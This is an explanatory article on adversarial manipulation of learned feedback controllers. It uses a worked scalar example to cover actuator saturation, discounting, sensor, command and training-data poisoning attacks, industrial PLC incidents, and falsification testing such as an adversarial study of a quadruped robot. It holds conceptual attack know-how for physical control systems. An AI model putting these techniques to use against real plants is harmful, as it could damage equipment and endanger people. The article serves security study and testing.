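# Adversarial manipulation and safety guarantees for learned feedback controllers in physical systems

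## Feedback control, cost and the adversary

A feedback controller measures a physical system, computes an action from the measurement, applies the action and measures again. Thermostats, cruise control and the flight computers of modern aircraft all work this way. Traditionally an engineer derived the controller from equations for the system. Today a computer may instead learn it from recorded data or by trial and error, and the result is often a neural network that nobody can read as a formula. Mobility Engineering's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* quotes a researcher who says that AI controllers in humanoid robots and robot dogs perform impressively but lack the formal guarantees that safety-critical systems need. A controller can do well on average and still cause serious physical damage under a few sequences of events, which an adversary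 may deliberately search for.

### The loop and its terms

Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a robot, an aircraft or a power grid. The plant's state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as positions and speeds, and its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. A disturbance is any outside influence on the plant that does not come from the controller, such as wind or a shove. The system runs in closed loop when the controller is connected, so that plant and controller act on each other in a cycle, and in open loop when there is no controller.

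One small system is enough to show most of the ideas:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The state x is a single number, the plant's error, or deviation from its target, such as the tilt of a balancing robot. At each step the plant multiplies this error by 1.2, the controller adds an action u, and the disturbance adds w. In open loop, an error of 1 grows past 5 in nine steps. The controller applies u = −0.7x, which gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), so an undisturbed error halves at every step. But the motor cannot deliver more than 1 in either direction, so the real rule is −0.7x clipped to the range −1 to 1. Once the error exceeds 10/7, about 1.43, the clip takes effect and the actuator is saturated.

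FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, explains stability as the property that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. Gain quantifies this as the largest ratio of a system's response to the disturbance that caused it. The example has a gain of 2 below saturation, because disturbances no larger than W can build up an error of at most W + W/2 + W/4 + ... = 2W.

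A running cost is a number that measures how bad the present state and action are. The example can use x², so an error of 2 has four times the cost of an error of 1. Cost alone is a poor measure of performance against an adversary, because the adversary can always raise it by pushing harder. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), which trains a controller against a simulated adversary, therefore compares the cost with the size of the disturbance, much as gain does.

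### Three ways to learn a controller

In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, observes the running cost and adjusts its rule to lower the expected total, usually discounting later costs by a factor slightly below 1 per step. This process could have produced the example's controller. If the running cost also includes an effort term of 25/14 (about 1.8) times u², and the motor never saturates during training, the rule that minimises the undiscounted total is exactly u = −0.7x.

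In imitation learning, designers record the states a plant passes through and the action an expert, human or computer, takes in each. They then fit a rule, typically a neural network, that reproduces those state-action pairs.

The third route is to design the controller directly from recorded data. Engineers feed the plant varied inputs, record its response, and compute a stabilising controller without first building a model. In this simple example, two undisturbed and suitably different steps contain all the information such a method needs, because two equations of the form x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) determine a and b.

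All three routes can produce −0.7x from experience in which the error never exceeded 1.43. That experience would contain no evidence that the motor has a limit.

### What a steady push does

Suppose first that no push exceeds 0.6. If the plant starts from rest, the error never exceeds 1.2, whatever the order and direction of the pushes. Since 1.2 is below 1.43, the motor always keeps up. The interval from −1.2 to 1.2 is a forward-invariant set, meaning that once the error is inside it, it stays inside.

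Now suppose someone pushes with a constant 0.8. If the motor had no limit, the error x would settle at 1.6. With the limit, x goes through 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, after which the motor stays at its maximum of 1. Each later step takes x to 1.2x − 0.2, which is always larger than the previous x. The error grows slowly at first (1.6, 1.72, 1.86), then faster, and reaches 5.46 at step 16.

Once the state x exceeds 5, it keeps growing even if the push stops. The plant adds 0.2x to the error at every step, which is more than 1 when x is above 5, and the motor can remove only 1. If the push ends at step 16, the state still passes 10 at step 30 and 100 at step 46. If the push ends one step earlier, with the state at 4.72, the plant recovers, but it needs 14 steps just to reach the range where the motor is no longer saturated.

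The threshold follows from the gain. A constant push w causes an error of 2w, which the motor can hold only if 2w is at most 10/7. So w must be at most 5/7, about 0.714.

| Constant push, starting from rest | What happens to the state |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | settles at 1.20 |
| 0.70 | settles at 1.40 |
| 0.72 | passes 5 at step 34 |
| 0.80 | passes 5 at step 16 |
| 1.00 | passes 5 at step 9 |

A tester who raised the push from 0.6 to 0.7 would see a slightly larger error and no reason for alarm. The threshold also applies only if the plant starts from rest. A push of 0.6 is harmless from rest, but under the same push a plant that starts anywhere above 2 diverges.

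Random testing does badly here. If each push has size 0.8 and a coin toss decides its direction, most pushes undo part of what the earlier ones did. The state can pass 5 within 16 steps only if all 16 pushes go the same way. An adversary can choose that sequence deliberately, but coin tosses produce it with a probability of only one in 32,768. A longer test offers more opportunities to pass 5, but each still needs a long and nearly unbroken run of pushes in the same direction.

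The mechanism is much older than machine learning. Stein (2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, lists it among three basic facts about unstable plants. With limited actuators, a controller can stabilise such a plant only locally, from states that are not too far out. His simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, shows the same sudden loss of stability. Small commands produce proportionate responses, but as the commands grow, the control surfaces reach their maximum speed, and a slightly larger command makes the aircraft diverge. Stein connects this with the crash of a Saab Gripen prototype on landing in February 1989. The Gripen was unstable by design, and the press reports he relied on attributed the crash to the behaviour of its conventionally designed control laws at the surfaces' speed limit, rather than to a hardware malfunction.

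*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives disturbance sizes beyond which no control rule can keep a plant with limited actuators inside a target region. The paper treats the disturbance as an attacker's input, and detecting an attack above such a size does not help the operator. In the running example, the corresponding limit is 5/6, about 0.833, if the controller has to act before it knows the next push. A push of 0.8 is therefore too strong for the rule −0.7x, although the motor is strong enough to counter it. The stiffer rule −1.2x, with the same clip, would hold the error at 0.8 indefinitely. The learner lost this margin by settling on the gentler rule to save effort.

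### Unbounded cost, and why bounded is not enough

An unbounded-cost trajectory is one that the plant can reach under the allowed inputs and whose running cost exceeds every limit. The example has no such trajectory when it starts from rest and pushes are limited to 0.6, but it has one when the limit is 0.8. A claim that a controller has no unbounded-cost trajectories is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which inputs are allowed.

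The definition concerns the running cost because the total can grow without limit even when the running cost stays bounded. Under the steady push of 0.6, the running cost climbs to 1.44 and stays there, and the plant is never more than 1.2 from its target. The total still reaches about 1.44 million after a million steps and eventually passes any figure. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 per step keeps this total from exceeding 144. Along the diverging trajectory, however, the running cost eventually grows by a factor of 1.44 per step, so even the discounted total is infinite for any discount factor above about 0.69.

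A real machine cannot follow an unbounded trajectory forever. The equation stops describing a robot, for example, when the robot hits the floor. An unbounded trajectory in the model means that nothing inside the loop will stop the growth, so something outside it must, such as an end stop, a fuse or the ground. Damage usually occurs early. If the example's plant breaks at an error of 3, the constant push of 0.8 breaks it at step 12, before recovery becomes impossible and while the running cost is still only 9.9.

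A bounded error can still destroy the plant. If the plant breaks at an error of 1.1, the push of 0.6 destroys it at step 4, even though the error would never have exceeded 1.2 and every theorem about boundedness holds. A certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties prove stability or safety, is therefore useful here only if the bound it establishes is below the point of damage. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) accordingly describes an attack's impact in terms of safe sets, the regions in which the state has to stay.

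### Where an adversary can get in

An adversary can attack a learned controller through the environment, the commands, the sensor readings or the training data. Each kind of attack changes a different part of the example.

The adversary controls w through the environment, for example by physically pushing the system. If the controller relies on cameras, the adversary may also use an object in the scene. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) lists stickers, patches, object textures and 3D-printed shapes among the means researchers have used to cause wrong perceptions or actions. Such attacks need no access to the computer, but the object has to be physically present.

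An adversary with access to the commands alters u before it reaches the motor. If the motor's limit does not apply to the added amount, adding 0.8 to the command has the same effect as a push of 0.8. The plant is lost far sooner if the adversary replaces the command altogether. With u held at +1 and no other disturbance, the state goes 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, and the plant is lost in four steps.

Sensor attacks falsify the readings that the control rule uses, without changing the rule or the motor. If every reading is 1 too low, the controller applies −0.7(x − 1), and the plant settles at an error of 1.4 while the instrument shows 0.4. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of attacks and faults in computer-controlled physical systems, describes a real mechanism. A single tone at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and output false rotation readings, and the drone loses stability when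 its attitude controller responds to them. This attack enters through the environment and does its damage through a sensor, so the points of access can overlap.

Bulusu also distinguishes false values from false timing, because delayed or reordered messages can do harm even when every reading is true. In the example, the loop stays stable if the controller receives each measurement one step late, but at two steps late it becomes unstable and the error swings more and more widely, even without any push.

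The fourth point of access is the data used to learn the controller, which lets the adversary change the learned gain of 0.7 itself. If the gain falls below 0.2, the closed loop multiplies errors by more than 1, and the plant diverges from even the smallest deviation without further interference. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes how to alter a record offline so that the design method is guaranteed to return a destabilising controller. The altered record remains consistent with a possible trajectory, so it is hard to recognise as false. However, *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* points out that training-time attacks on robots tend to assume both access to the victim's learning system and the ability to place physical triggers later, which it considers often unrealistic.

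Teixeira and colleagues characterise an adversary by what it knows about the system, which signals it can read and which it can change. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the common assumption that the adversary knows the plant, controller, alarm and alarm threshold, which is pessimistic but serves as a worst-case benchmark. It also follows the usual assumption that the adversary can change sensor signals or actuator signals but not both. This restriction matters because an adversary with full knowledge and both kinds of access can mount an attack that no standard detector can catch.

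### Attacks on industrial controllers

Attackers have manipulated industrial controllers for well over a decade. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed how machines in Iran's nuclear programme ran while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it caused substantial physical damage. It targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and conveyor belts.

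PLCs are also the subject of the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies in April and updated in July. It describes an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, in which a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 Unitronics devices and replaced their programs with malicious ones. In the 2026 campaign, attackers reached internet-exposed PLCs in water, energy and government facilities and altered or deleted parts of their programs. The changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without warning. The attackers also falsified the data on operators' displays. At one site they left the ordinary program running and added instructions that overrode those that kept the process within safe limits.

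Some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* (2026), an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that the advisory does not document a catastrophic physical failure.

Another wave of attacks hit American water utilities in late July 2026. Attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems that month, according to a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency count reported in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). They changed passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out, and some utilities issued boil-water notices or ran their plants by hand. The FBI reported loss of pressure and flooding, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). The targets included more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota, though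 state officials said drinking water there remained safe. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* quotes an industry executive who thought exposed controllers and default passwords may have been all the attackers needed. Neither the FBI nor Minnesota had named a culprit at the time.

None of these incidents is known to have involved a learned controller. The attackers replaced or overrode conventional control logic, and an attacker who can rewrite a program does not need to search for a weak trajectory in it. However, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agencies warned in August 2026 of attack scripts written with AI and aimed at Siemens PLCs.

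The closest public cases with a learned component are accidents. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions fatal collisions of automated vehicles whose perception models misclassified pedestrians or missed obstacles in rare light or weather. These models gave the controller its information about the road, and their errors did not require an attacker. It is harder to establish whether anyone has deliberately made a learned controller fail in service, because an operator might mistake such an attack for an ordinary malfunction, particularly if the plant broke within a dozen steps and every logged command was within its limits.

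## How training leaves trajectories of unbounded cost

The rule −0.7x is the exact optimum of its training problem, but a steady push of 0.8 drives the plant past the point where it can recover. This can happen because a training score is an average or weighted sum over the runs the learner experienced. A trajectory of unbounded cost can be absent from those runs or carry almost no weight in the score.

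### Averages over sampled conditions

Suppose every training episode has 16 steps, and at each step a coin toss decides whether the push is +0.8 or −0.8. The error passes 5 in only one run in 32,768. The running cost at the last step of such a failed run is about 30. Weighted by its probability, this adds about 0.001 to an expected running cost of about 0.9, so eliminating the failure would improve the learner's score by a tenth of a per cent.

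The stiffer rule −1.2x survives the steady push, but on coin-toss runs its average cost is about 2.3 per step once effort is included, against about 1.6 for −0.7x. More training on the same distribution therefore leads more reliably to the fragile rule, −0.7x. The learner also has to estimate average cost from a sample, and 10,000 episodes have only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one failed run. Designers often widen the sample by randomising masses, friction and pushes, but the learner still optimises an average.

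### Discounting

Take a state that starts at 1 and grows by 2% a step. Its quadratic cost grows by a factor of 1.02² = 1.0404 per step, without limit. With a discount factor of 0.95, each step's contribution to the total is 0.95 × 1.0404 = 0.98838 times the previous one, and the sum is

1 + 0.98838 + 0.98838² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.98838) ≈ 86.

By step 233 the error has passed 100 and the running cost 10,000, yet that step adds only 0.07 to the total. A plant whose error stayed at 2.1 forever would have a higher total cost, 88, so a learner that compared the two totals would select the plant that diverges.

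A discounted quadratic cost stays finite as long as the state grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step, where γ is the discount factor. The state can therefore grow by up to 2.6% per step when γ is 0.95, and by up to 0.5% when γ is 0.99.

The optimal controller does not always stabilize the plant, so it matters that a diverging plant can receive a finite score. *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens for linear plants with quadratic costs. Discounting by γ is equivalent to solving the undiscounted problem for a plant whose coefficients are all multiplied by √γ. At γ = 0.25, the running example's growth factor of 1.2 becomes 0.6. This plant settles without control, so the optimal controller applies little.

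The table applies this to the running example, using the effort term that made −0.7x optimal. The motor's limit is ignored during training and restored afterwards.

| Discount factor | Optimal rule | Largest steady push the plant survives from rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70x | 0.714 |
| 0.95 | −0.68x | 0.706 |
| 0.9 | −0.66x | 0.696 |
| 0.5 | −0.42x | 0.518 |
| 0.25 | −0.20x | none |

Smaller pushes from an adversary can make the plant diverge long before it becomes unstable on its own. At 0.9, the plant diverges under a push of 0.7, where it previously settled at 1.40. At 0.5, it also diverges under a push of 0.6. Below 0.25, it diverges from any nonzero error even without a push.

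Raising the discount factor also does not always improve stability. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant with two state variables that is stable without control. The discounted-optimal controller makes it unstable for discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, but keeps it stable on either side of that range.

Reinforcement learning normally uses much higher discount factors than these. But the factor applies per step, so the length of time it covers depends on how fast the controller runs. A factor of 0.99 gives substantial weight to roughly the next 100 steps, which is a tenth of a second for a controller that acts 1,000 times a second. A slow drift in a heavy machine may take much longer than that to incur a large cost.

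### When discounted control is stable

The known guarantees mostly rest on one identity for V(x), the smallest discounted total cost achievable from state x. Under the optimal controller, V(x) equals the current running cost plus γ times V at the next state. V therefore decreases at a step exactly when the current cost exceeds (1 − γ)V. If it decreases everywhere, V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that the plant settles.

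Gaitsgory and colleagues turn this into a checkable condition. The plant is stable if V(x) is at most C times the smallest running cost possible at x, with C below 1/(1 − γ). For the running example without its motor limit, this guarantees stability for discount factors above 0.44, although the true boundary is 0.25. The gap is much wider in their two-variable example, where the condition holds only above 0.846 but the loop stays stable down to about 0.311.

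de Brusse and colleagues narrow such gaps for linear plants. In their example an older test certifies only factors from 0.97 up, and their new one certifies everything from 0.30 up. They also give an exact test, which adds a correction term to V, and a way of updating a controller that keeps the loop stable at every iteration. With a known linear plant nobody needs these tests, because the closed loop's eigenvalues settle the matter. They are useful to a learner that has estimated V and wants to certify stability from it.

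All of this assumes that the cost depends on the state in the right way. Gaitsgory and colleagues also consider x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with a cost of u² alone. Without limits on the state, the optimal policy is to do nothing, at zero cost, while the state doubles at every step. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, exclude such cases for general nonlinear plants by requiring detectability, which roughly means that the state cannot stay large while the cost stays small. They also require that some control can bring the plant to its target at reasonable cost. Then, for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, the optimal policy brings the plant from that set into that neighbourhood if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

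The corresponding result for plants with random disturbances is weaker. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove recurrence, meaning that the state keeps returning to the neighbourhood of the target. Recurrence alone does not limit how far the state strays between visits.

Convergence of the learning algorithm does not guarantee these conditions. Many algorithms work by solving the Bellman equation, which is the identity above with the best action chosen at each state. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that for linear plants with discounted quadratic cost, at most one of the equation's solutions gives a stable loop, and that solution exists only if the discounting is slow enough. The other solutions also satisfy the equation exactly, so a learner can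 reduce its equation error to zero and still produce an unstable controller.

### Episodes that end too soon

The steady push of 0.72 destabilises the running example only slowly. After an episode of 20 steps, the error would be 1.71, not much worse than the harmless 1.40 under a push of 0.70. A reader could not tell from the log that the first plant is about to go out of control while the second is safe.

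Stopping at failure can be worse, because it may reward the failure. Suppose the plant breaks at an error of 3 and the simulator ends the episode there. Under the push of 0.8, the rule −0.7x breaks the plant at step 12 with a summed cost (x² only) of 48. The rule −1.2x holds the error at 0.8 for 100 steps and accumulates 64, so the rule that breaks the plant has the lower total cost. A failure penalty of 16 would reverse the ranking, but if the episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the penalty would have to be almost 600. Lengthening the episodes to make the test stricter can therefore bring the problem back.

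The closest theory concerns model predictive control, in which the controller plans N steps ahead with a model, applies the first action and then plans again. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, prove stability whenever

(model-error term) + B(1 − γ) + B²e^(−N/B) < 1.

B measures how hard the plant is to control. From any state, the lowest undiscounted total cost is at most B times a quadratic cost of that state. The terms for model error, discounting and a short horizon must add up to no more than 1.

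For their inverted pendulum, B is about 9.6. The horizon term alone exceeds the budget when the controller plans fewer than 44 steps ahead, and the guarantee covers their model error at every horizon of 45 steps or more. A discount factor of 0.95 uses 0.48 of the budget, but it also makes V less sensitive to model error, and in this example the plant tolerates slightly more error with discounting than without. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a pendulum that fails it may still be stable.

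### States that training never reached

A training score doesn't measure the controller's behaviour in states that no training run visited. If every run keeps the running example's error below 1.43, a neural network can fit −0.7x perfectly on that range and do anything outside it. Suppose its output equals −0.7x up to 1.43 and then shrinks linearly to zero at an error of 2. The network gets the same training score as the clipped rule, but it brings the undisturbed plant back only from errors below 1.79, while the clipped rule does so from any error below 5.

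The guarantee by Moldenhauer and colleagues is similarly restricted to a region in which someone has bounded the model's error. For a model learned from data, this means a region with enough data. The plant must also start in a smaller forward-invariant set inside that region. An adversary's obvious first aim is therefore to push the state out of the region that the data cover. Imitation learning is especially vulnerable to this because a good expert rarely visits states from which recovery is difficult.

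### Controllers that learn while they operate

A controller that keeps learning in service could in principle correct these gaps as it encounters them. In *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, Ho (2026) works out exactly how well such a controller can do in the simplest case. The plant is x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), starting from rest. Its pole a, the factor by which the plant multiplies its error at each step (1.2 in the running example), is constant, but the controller knows only that it lies between −D and D. An adversary picks the pole and every disturbance w(t), each of size at most 1. The controller tries to minimize the peak, the largest error ever reached.

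The smallest peak that any controller can guarantee is 1 + D. It would be 1 if the pole were known, so not knowing the plant raises it by D.

No controller can do better, and the proof takes two steps:

1. The controller commits to its first action u(0) before it has learned anything. The adversary pushes with full strength in the same direction, so the error reaches at least 1. The plant started at zero, where the pole multiplies nothing, so this movement contains no information about a.
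2. The next action u(1) can depend only on what the controller has observed, which fits every possible pole equally well. The adversary takes whichever of D and −D drives the error in the same direction as u(1), and adds a full push in that direction too. The error is then at least D + 1.

The controller cannot avoid this by acting randomly. Ho's optimal controller achieves the bound by tracking the interval of poles that fit the data so far. At each step it cancels the motion that would occur if the pole were at the interval's midpoint. An observation made at error x confines the pole to a window of width 2/|x|, so larger errors give more information about the pole. If the interval has length L, the next error is at most L|x|/2 + 1, and Ho proves that L|x| never exceeds 2D. With D = 5, the worst attack moves the error from 0 to 1 and then to 6. The controller learns the pole exactly from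 that spike, and the error never exceeds 1 again.

The result depends on the pole staying constant. If the adversary can change the pole at every step and D is at least 1, no controller can guarantee a finite peak.

Many adaptive schemes first excite the plant with small test inputs to identify it and then freeze the controller, an approach that also does badly in this game. While the state is at zero, the adversary can cancel any test input no larger than 1 with an equal and opposite push, so the plant does not move and the controller learns nothing. Once the controller has frozen its estimate, the adversary picks a pole at least D away from that estimate and starts pushing. For D of 1 or more, the error then grows without limit. Larger test inputs avoid this outcome, but they make the worst-case peak at least 1 + 2D.

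### Regret and peak

Researchers usually judge controllers that learn online by regret, the controller's accumulated cost minus that of a benchmark controller with complete information in advance. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average cost per step approaches the benchmark's. Ho shows that a controller can do well on regret and very badly on its worst-case peak, or the reverse.

A controller can have excellent regret by the usual standard and still have an infinite worst-case peak. Suppose the cost is 1 at every step where the error exceeds a threshold slightly above 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the peak-optimal controller is modified to add isolated test inputs at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last, with no upper limit. Each test input causes at most three steps with cost 1, and there are only about log T test inputs in T steps, so the regret is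 logarithmic while the worst-case peak is infinite. The rate depends on the choice of cost, since this one counts an error of a million the same as an error of 2. If the cost is instead the size of the error, and the test inputs are suitably chosen, the regret grows like √T. The average regret per step still goes to zero, and the peak is still infinite.

Conversely, the peak-optimal controller can have linear regret. Let D = 5 and the true pole be 1, and suppose the adversary pushes only once, by 1/6. The controller's interval for the pole runs from −5 to 5, with midpoint 0, so the controller does nothing. Because the true pole is 1, the error stays at 1/6, which is too small to rule out any pole in the interval, and the controller never learns. A benchmark controller given the true pole would have removed the error at once. If the cost is the size of the error, regret grows by 1/6 per step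 forever, reaching about 1,000 after 6,000 steps, even though the plant is never in danger.

### The case for regret and average cost

That second example can also count against the peak criterion, because an operator who pays for every unit of error would not want a controller that leaves an error of 1/6 in place for years. Minimising the peak limits the worst error but ignores the cost at every other moment. Regret is also a natural measure when nobody knows the costs beforehand. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (2026) uses it because an adversary may choose the sequence of costs, so the controller has no known optimum to converge to.

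Under some conditions, a bound on regret even guarantees stability. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a fixed linear rule controls a linear plant with bounded adversarial disturbances, regret grows at most linearly if and only if the closed loop is stable. The cost must be at least some fixed multiple of the squared state, so that a large state always incurs a large cost. Discounting breaks this requirement because the weight on later costs shrinks towards zero, and the paper gives an example of an unstable loop with linear regret under discounting.

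This does not contradict Ho, because his controller with ever larger test inputs is not a fixed linear rule, and Karapetyan and colleagues require only linear regret, a weak standard in online learning. But the equivalence does not cover the running example either, since the motor's limit makes its rule nonlinear. Stability also does not establish whether the peak is below the point of damage.

A more practical answer is to minimise regret subject to a safety constraint. In *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues (2020) achieve logarithmic regret against the best controller that respects a limit on gain, and every controller along the way respects the same limit. They test the method on a simulated chemical plant under arbitrary disturbances and a denial-of-service attack. Their limit bounds the total energy of the response relative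 to that of the disturbance, so it can still allow one large spike among many small errors. For equipment that breaks once the error reaches a certain size, the constraint has to limit the peak error. *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026) combines a regret bound with a reference governor, a component that adjusts the target so that the plant stays within its constraints. The regret bound grows with the total size of the disturbances, which is unavoidable when an adversary can keep pushing the plant away from its best operating point.

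Ho's theorem is exact for a plant with one state variable that the controller measures perfectly, a known limit on the disturbances and an actuator of unlimited strength. With D = 1.2 and pushes of up to 1, the error can spike to 2.2, and cancelling the resulting motion takes an action of 2.64, but the motor in the running example can deliver only 1. A weaker motor or a noisy sensor can only make control harder, so 1 + D is still a lower bound on the peak for such scalar plants, but the controller is no longer guaranteed to keep the error within it. For n state variables, Ho conjectures that the peak grows roughly like Dⁿ, because the adversary may be able to cause one spike for each direction in which it can hide information from the controller. If that is right, a robot with a dozen poorly known state variables could not safely learn its own dynamics from scratch while under attack.

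## Searching for inputs that make a controller fail

Ordinary training runs can miss failures, so testers have to look for them on purpose. Falsification is a search, normally run in a simulator, for an input that makes a controller violate its specification. The tester only has to be able to feed in inputs and record the resulting trajectory, and doesn't need to understand the controller or have equations for the plant.

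### Falsification step by step

The tester first fixes the allowed inputs. In the running example, suppose these are 12 pushes of size 0.8, each in either direction, with the plant starting from rest.

The next step is to turn the specification into a score that measures how close a run came to failure. If the plant breaks at an error of 3, the score can be 3 minus the error at step 12. A positive score means the plant still had some margin at that step, and a negative score means it broke.

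An optimiser then proposes inputs, the simulator runs them, and the optimiser uses the scores to choose what to try next. Only two of the 4,096 possible sequences make this plant fail, the two in which all pushes go the same way. Choosing each push by coin toss takes about 2,000 runs on average to find one of them. A search that uses the score takes at most 13 runs. It starts from any sequence, reverses one push at a time and keeps each reversal that lowers the score. A positive push always raises the final error, so after the search has tried all 12 reversals, every push is positive and the error reaches 3.15. A pass or fail result could not guide this search, because almost every sequence passes.

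Engineers often write specifications in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on signals over time, and a program computes the score from the formula. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input consists of throttle values at seven points in time and brake values at three. With full throttle at only the first three points, the speed peaks at 119.6 during those 20 seconds, and the score is about 0.4. With full throttle at all seven, the speed reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.2, where the negative sign means that the car violated the specification.

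Their own tool uses a language model to propose the inputs and includes the signal names in the prompt. On this specification it succeeded at the first simulation in all ten runs, since names like "throttle" and "speed" suggest which inputs to try. Random sampling failed in all ten runs, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. The tool ranked first on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications, including two ties.

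An optimised search does not always gain this much. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020) shifted learned controllers slightly off safe trajectories and checked whether they failed. They compared random shifts with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next test. Bayesian optimisation raised the share of violations from 0.01% to 2.60% for a simulated F-16, but only from 1.71% to 1.97% for one controller of a hopping robot.

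### When the search finds nothing

A search may miss failures that a better method would find. In the benchmarks used by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, random sampling never made the F-16's ground collision avoidance system fail in ten runs, while two other tools did so on the first simulation in every run. For a steam condenser with a neural network controller, random sampling and the language model found no failures. FReaK, which fits a simplified model of the plant and searches that instead, found a failure in each of its ten runs, after about 45 simulations on average.

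A more sophisticated tool can miss failures that a simpler one finds. On another neural network controller, random sampling found a failure in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. The language model did so in only one run, although it had a smaller budget of 100 simulations per run. A report that testing found no failure is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the tool, the simulation budget and the allowed inputs.

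If 1,000 independent random tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 0.3% per run. This bound applies only to inputs sampled the way the tester sampled them, and an adversary has no reason to choose inputs that way.

An optimised search gives no such probability, because each test depends on the earlier ones. A search that finds nothing is more informative if the same tool, with the same budget, has found failures in similar controllers. Where testers concentrate their effort also matters. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) questions whether testing the most difficult tasks is enough, and recommends spreading tests evenly over the input space when those tasks expose no failures. Only verification, a proof that covers every allowed input, can rule out failures.

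### Adversaries that react to the plant

The searches above choose a whole input sequence before the run begins. A tester can instead use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that observes the plant and picks each disturbance in response. The controller under test stays fixed and is part of the adversary's environment.

Adaptive stress testing uses this approach to find the most likely failure rather than any failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a well-known early use, in which Lee and colleagues tested a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft by searching for the most likely trajectories that end in a mid-air collision.

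The most likely failure can look quite different from the most obvious one. If pushes on the running example are independent and normally distributed around zero, the most likely failure is the one with the smallest sum of squared pushes. Twelve pushes of 0.8 bring the error to 3, and their squares sum to 7.7. Six pushes of 0.34, 0.68, 1.36, 1.13, 0.95 and 0.79 also bring the error to 3, but their squares sum to only 5.2. The largest push comes just as the motor saturates. This second sequence matters to an engineer worried about natural disturbances, but it cannot occur if a physical limit keeps every push below 0.8.

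### The ETH Zurich quadruped study

The best-known demonstration on a real robot is in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), where Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked two learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was deliberately simple and walked without seeing the terrain. The other rarely failed in the field and had been part of a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in tunnels and caves.

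In simulation, the simple controller had to walk the robot forward on flat ground while the adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 100 newtons (roughly the weight of 10 kilograms) along each horizontal axis. Four standard push tests used forces in the same range for comparison: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and a short impact. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time, while none of the standard tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials.

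One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also attacked the same controller with joysticks, for five minutes each. Only three made the robot fall, and their average times for a successful attack ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An adversary restricted to similar information and to five actions per second needed 1.38 seconds. So both ordinary push tests and skilled human testers can give a false sense of security, although the volunteers had only five minutes to learn the robot's weaknesses.

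The competition controller was harder to break. The adversary could alter the velocity commands, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation and apply forces to its feet, all within tight limits on size and rate of change. Combining any two of these attacks was enough to make the controller fail, but no single attack was.

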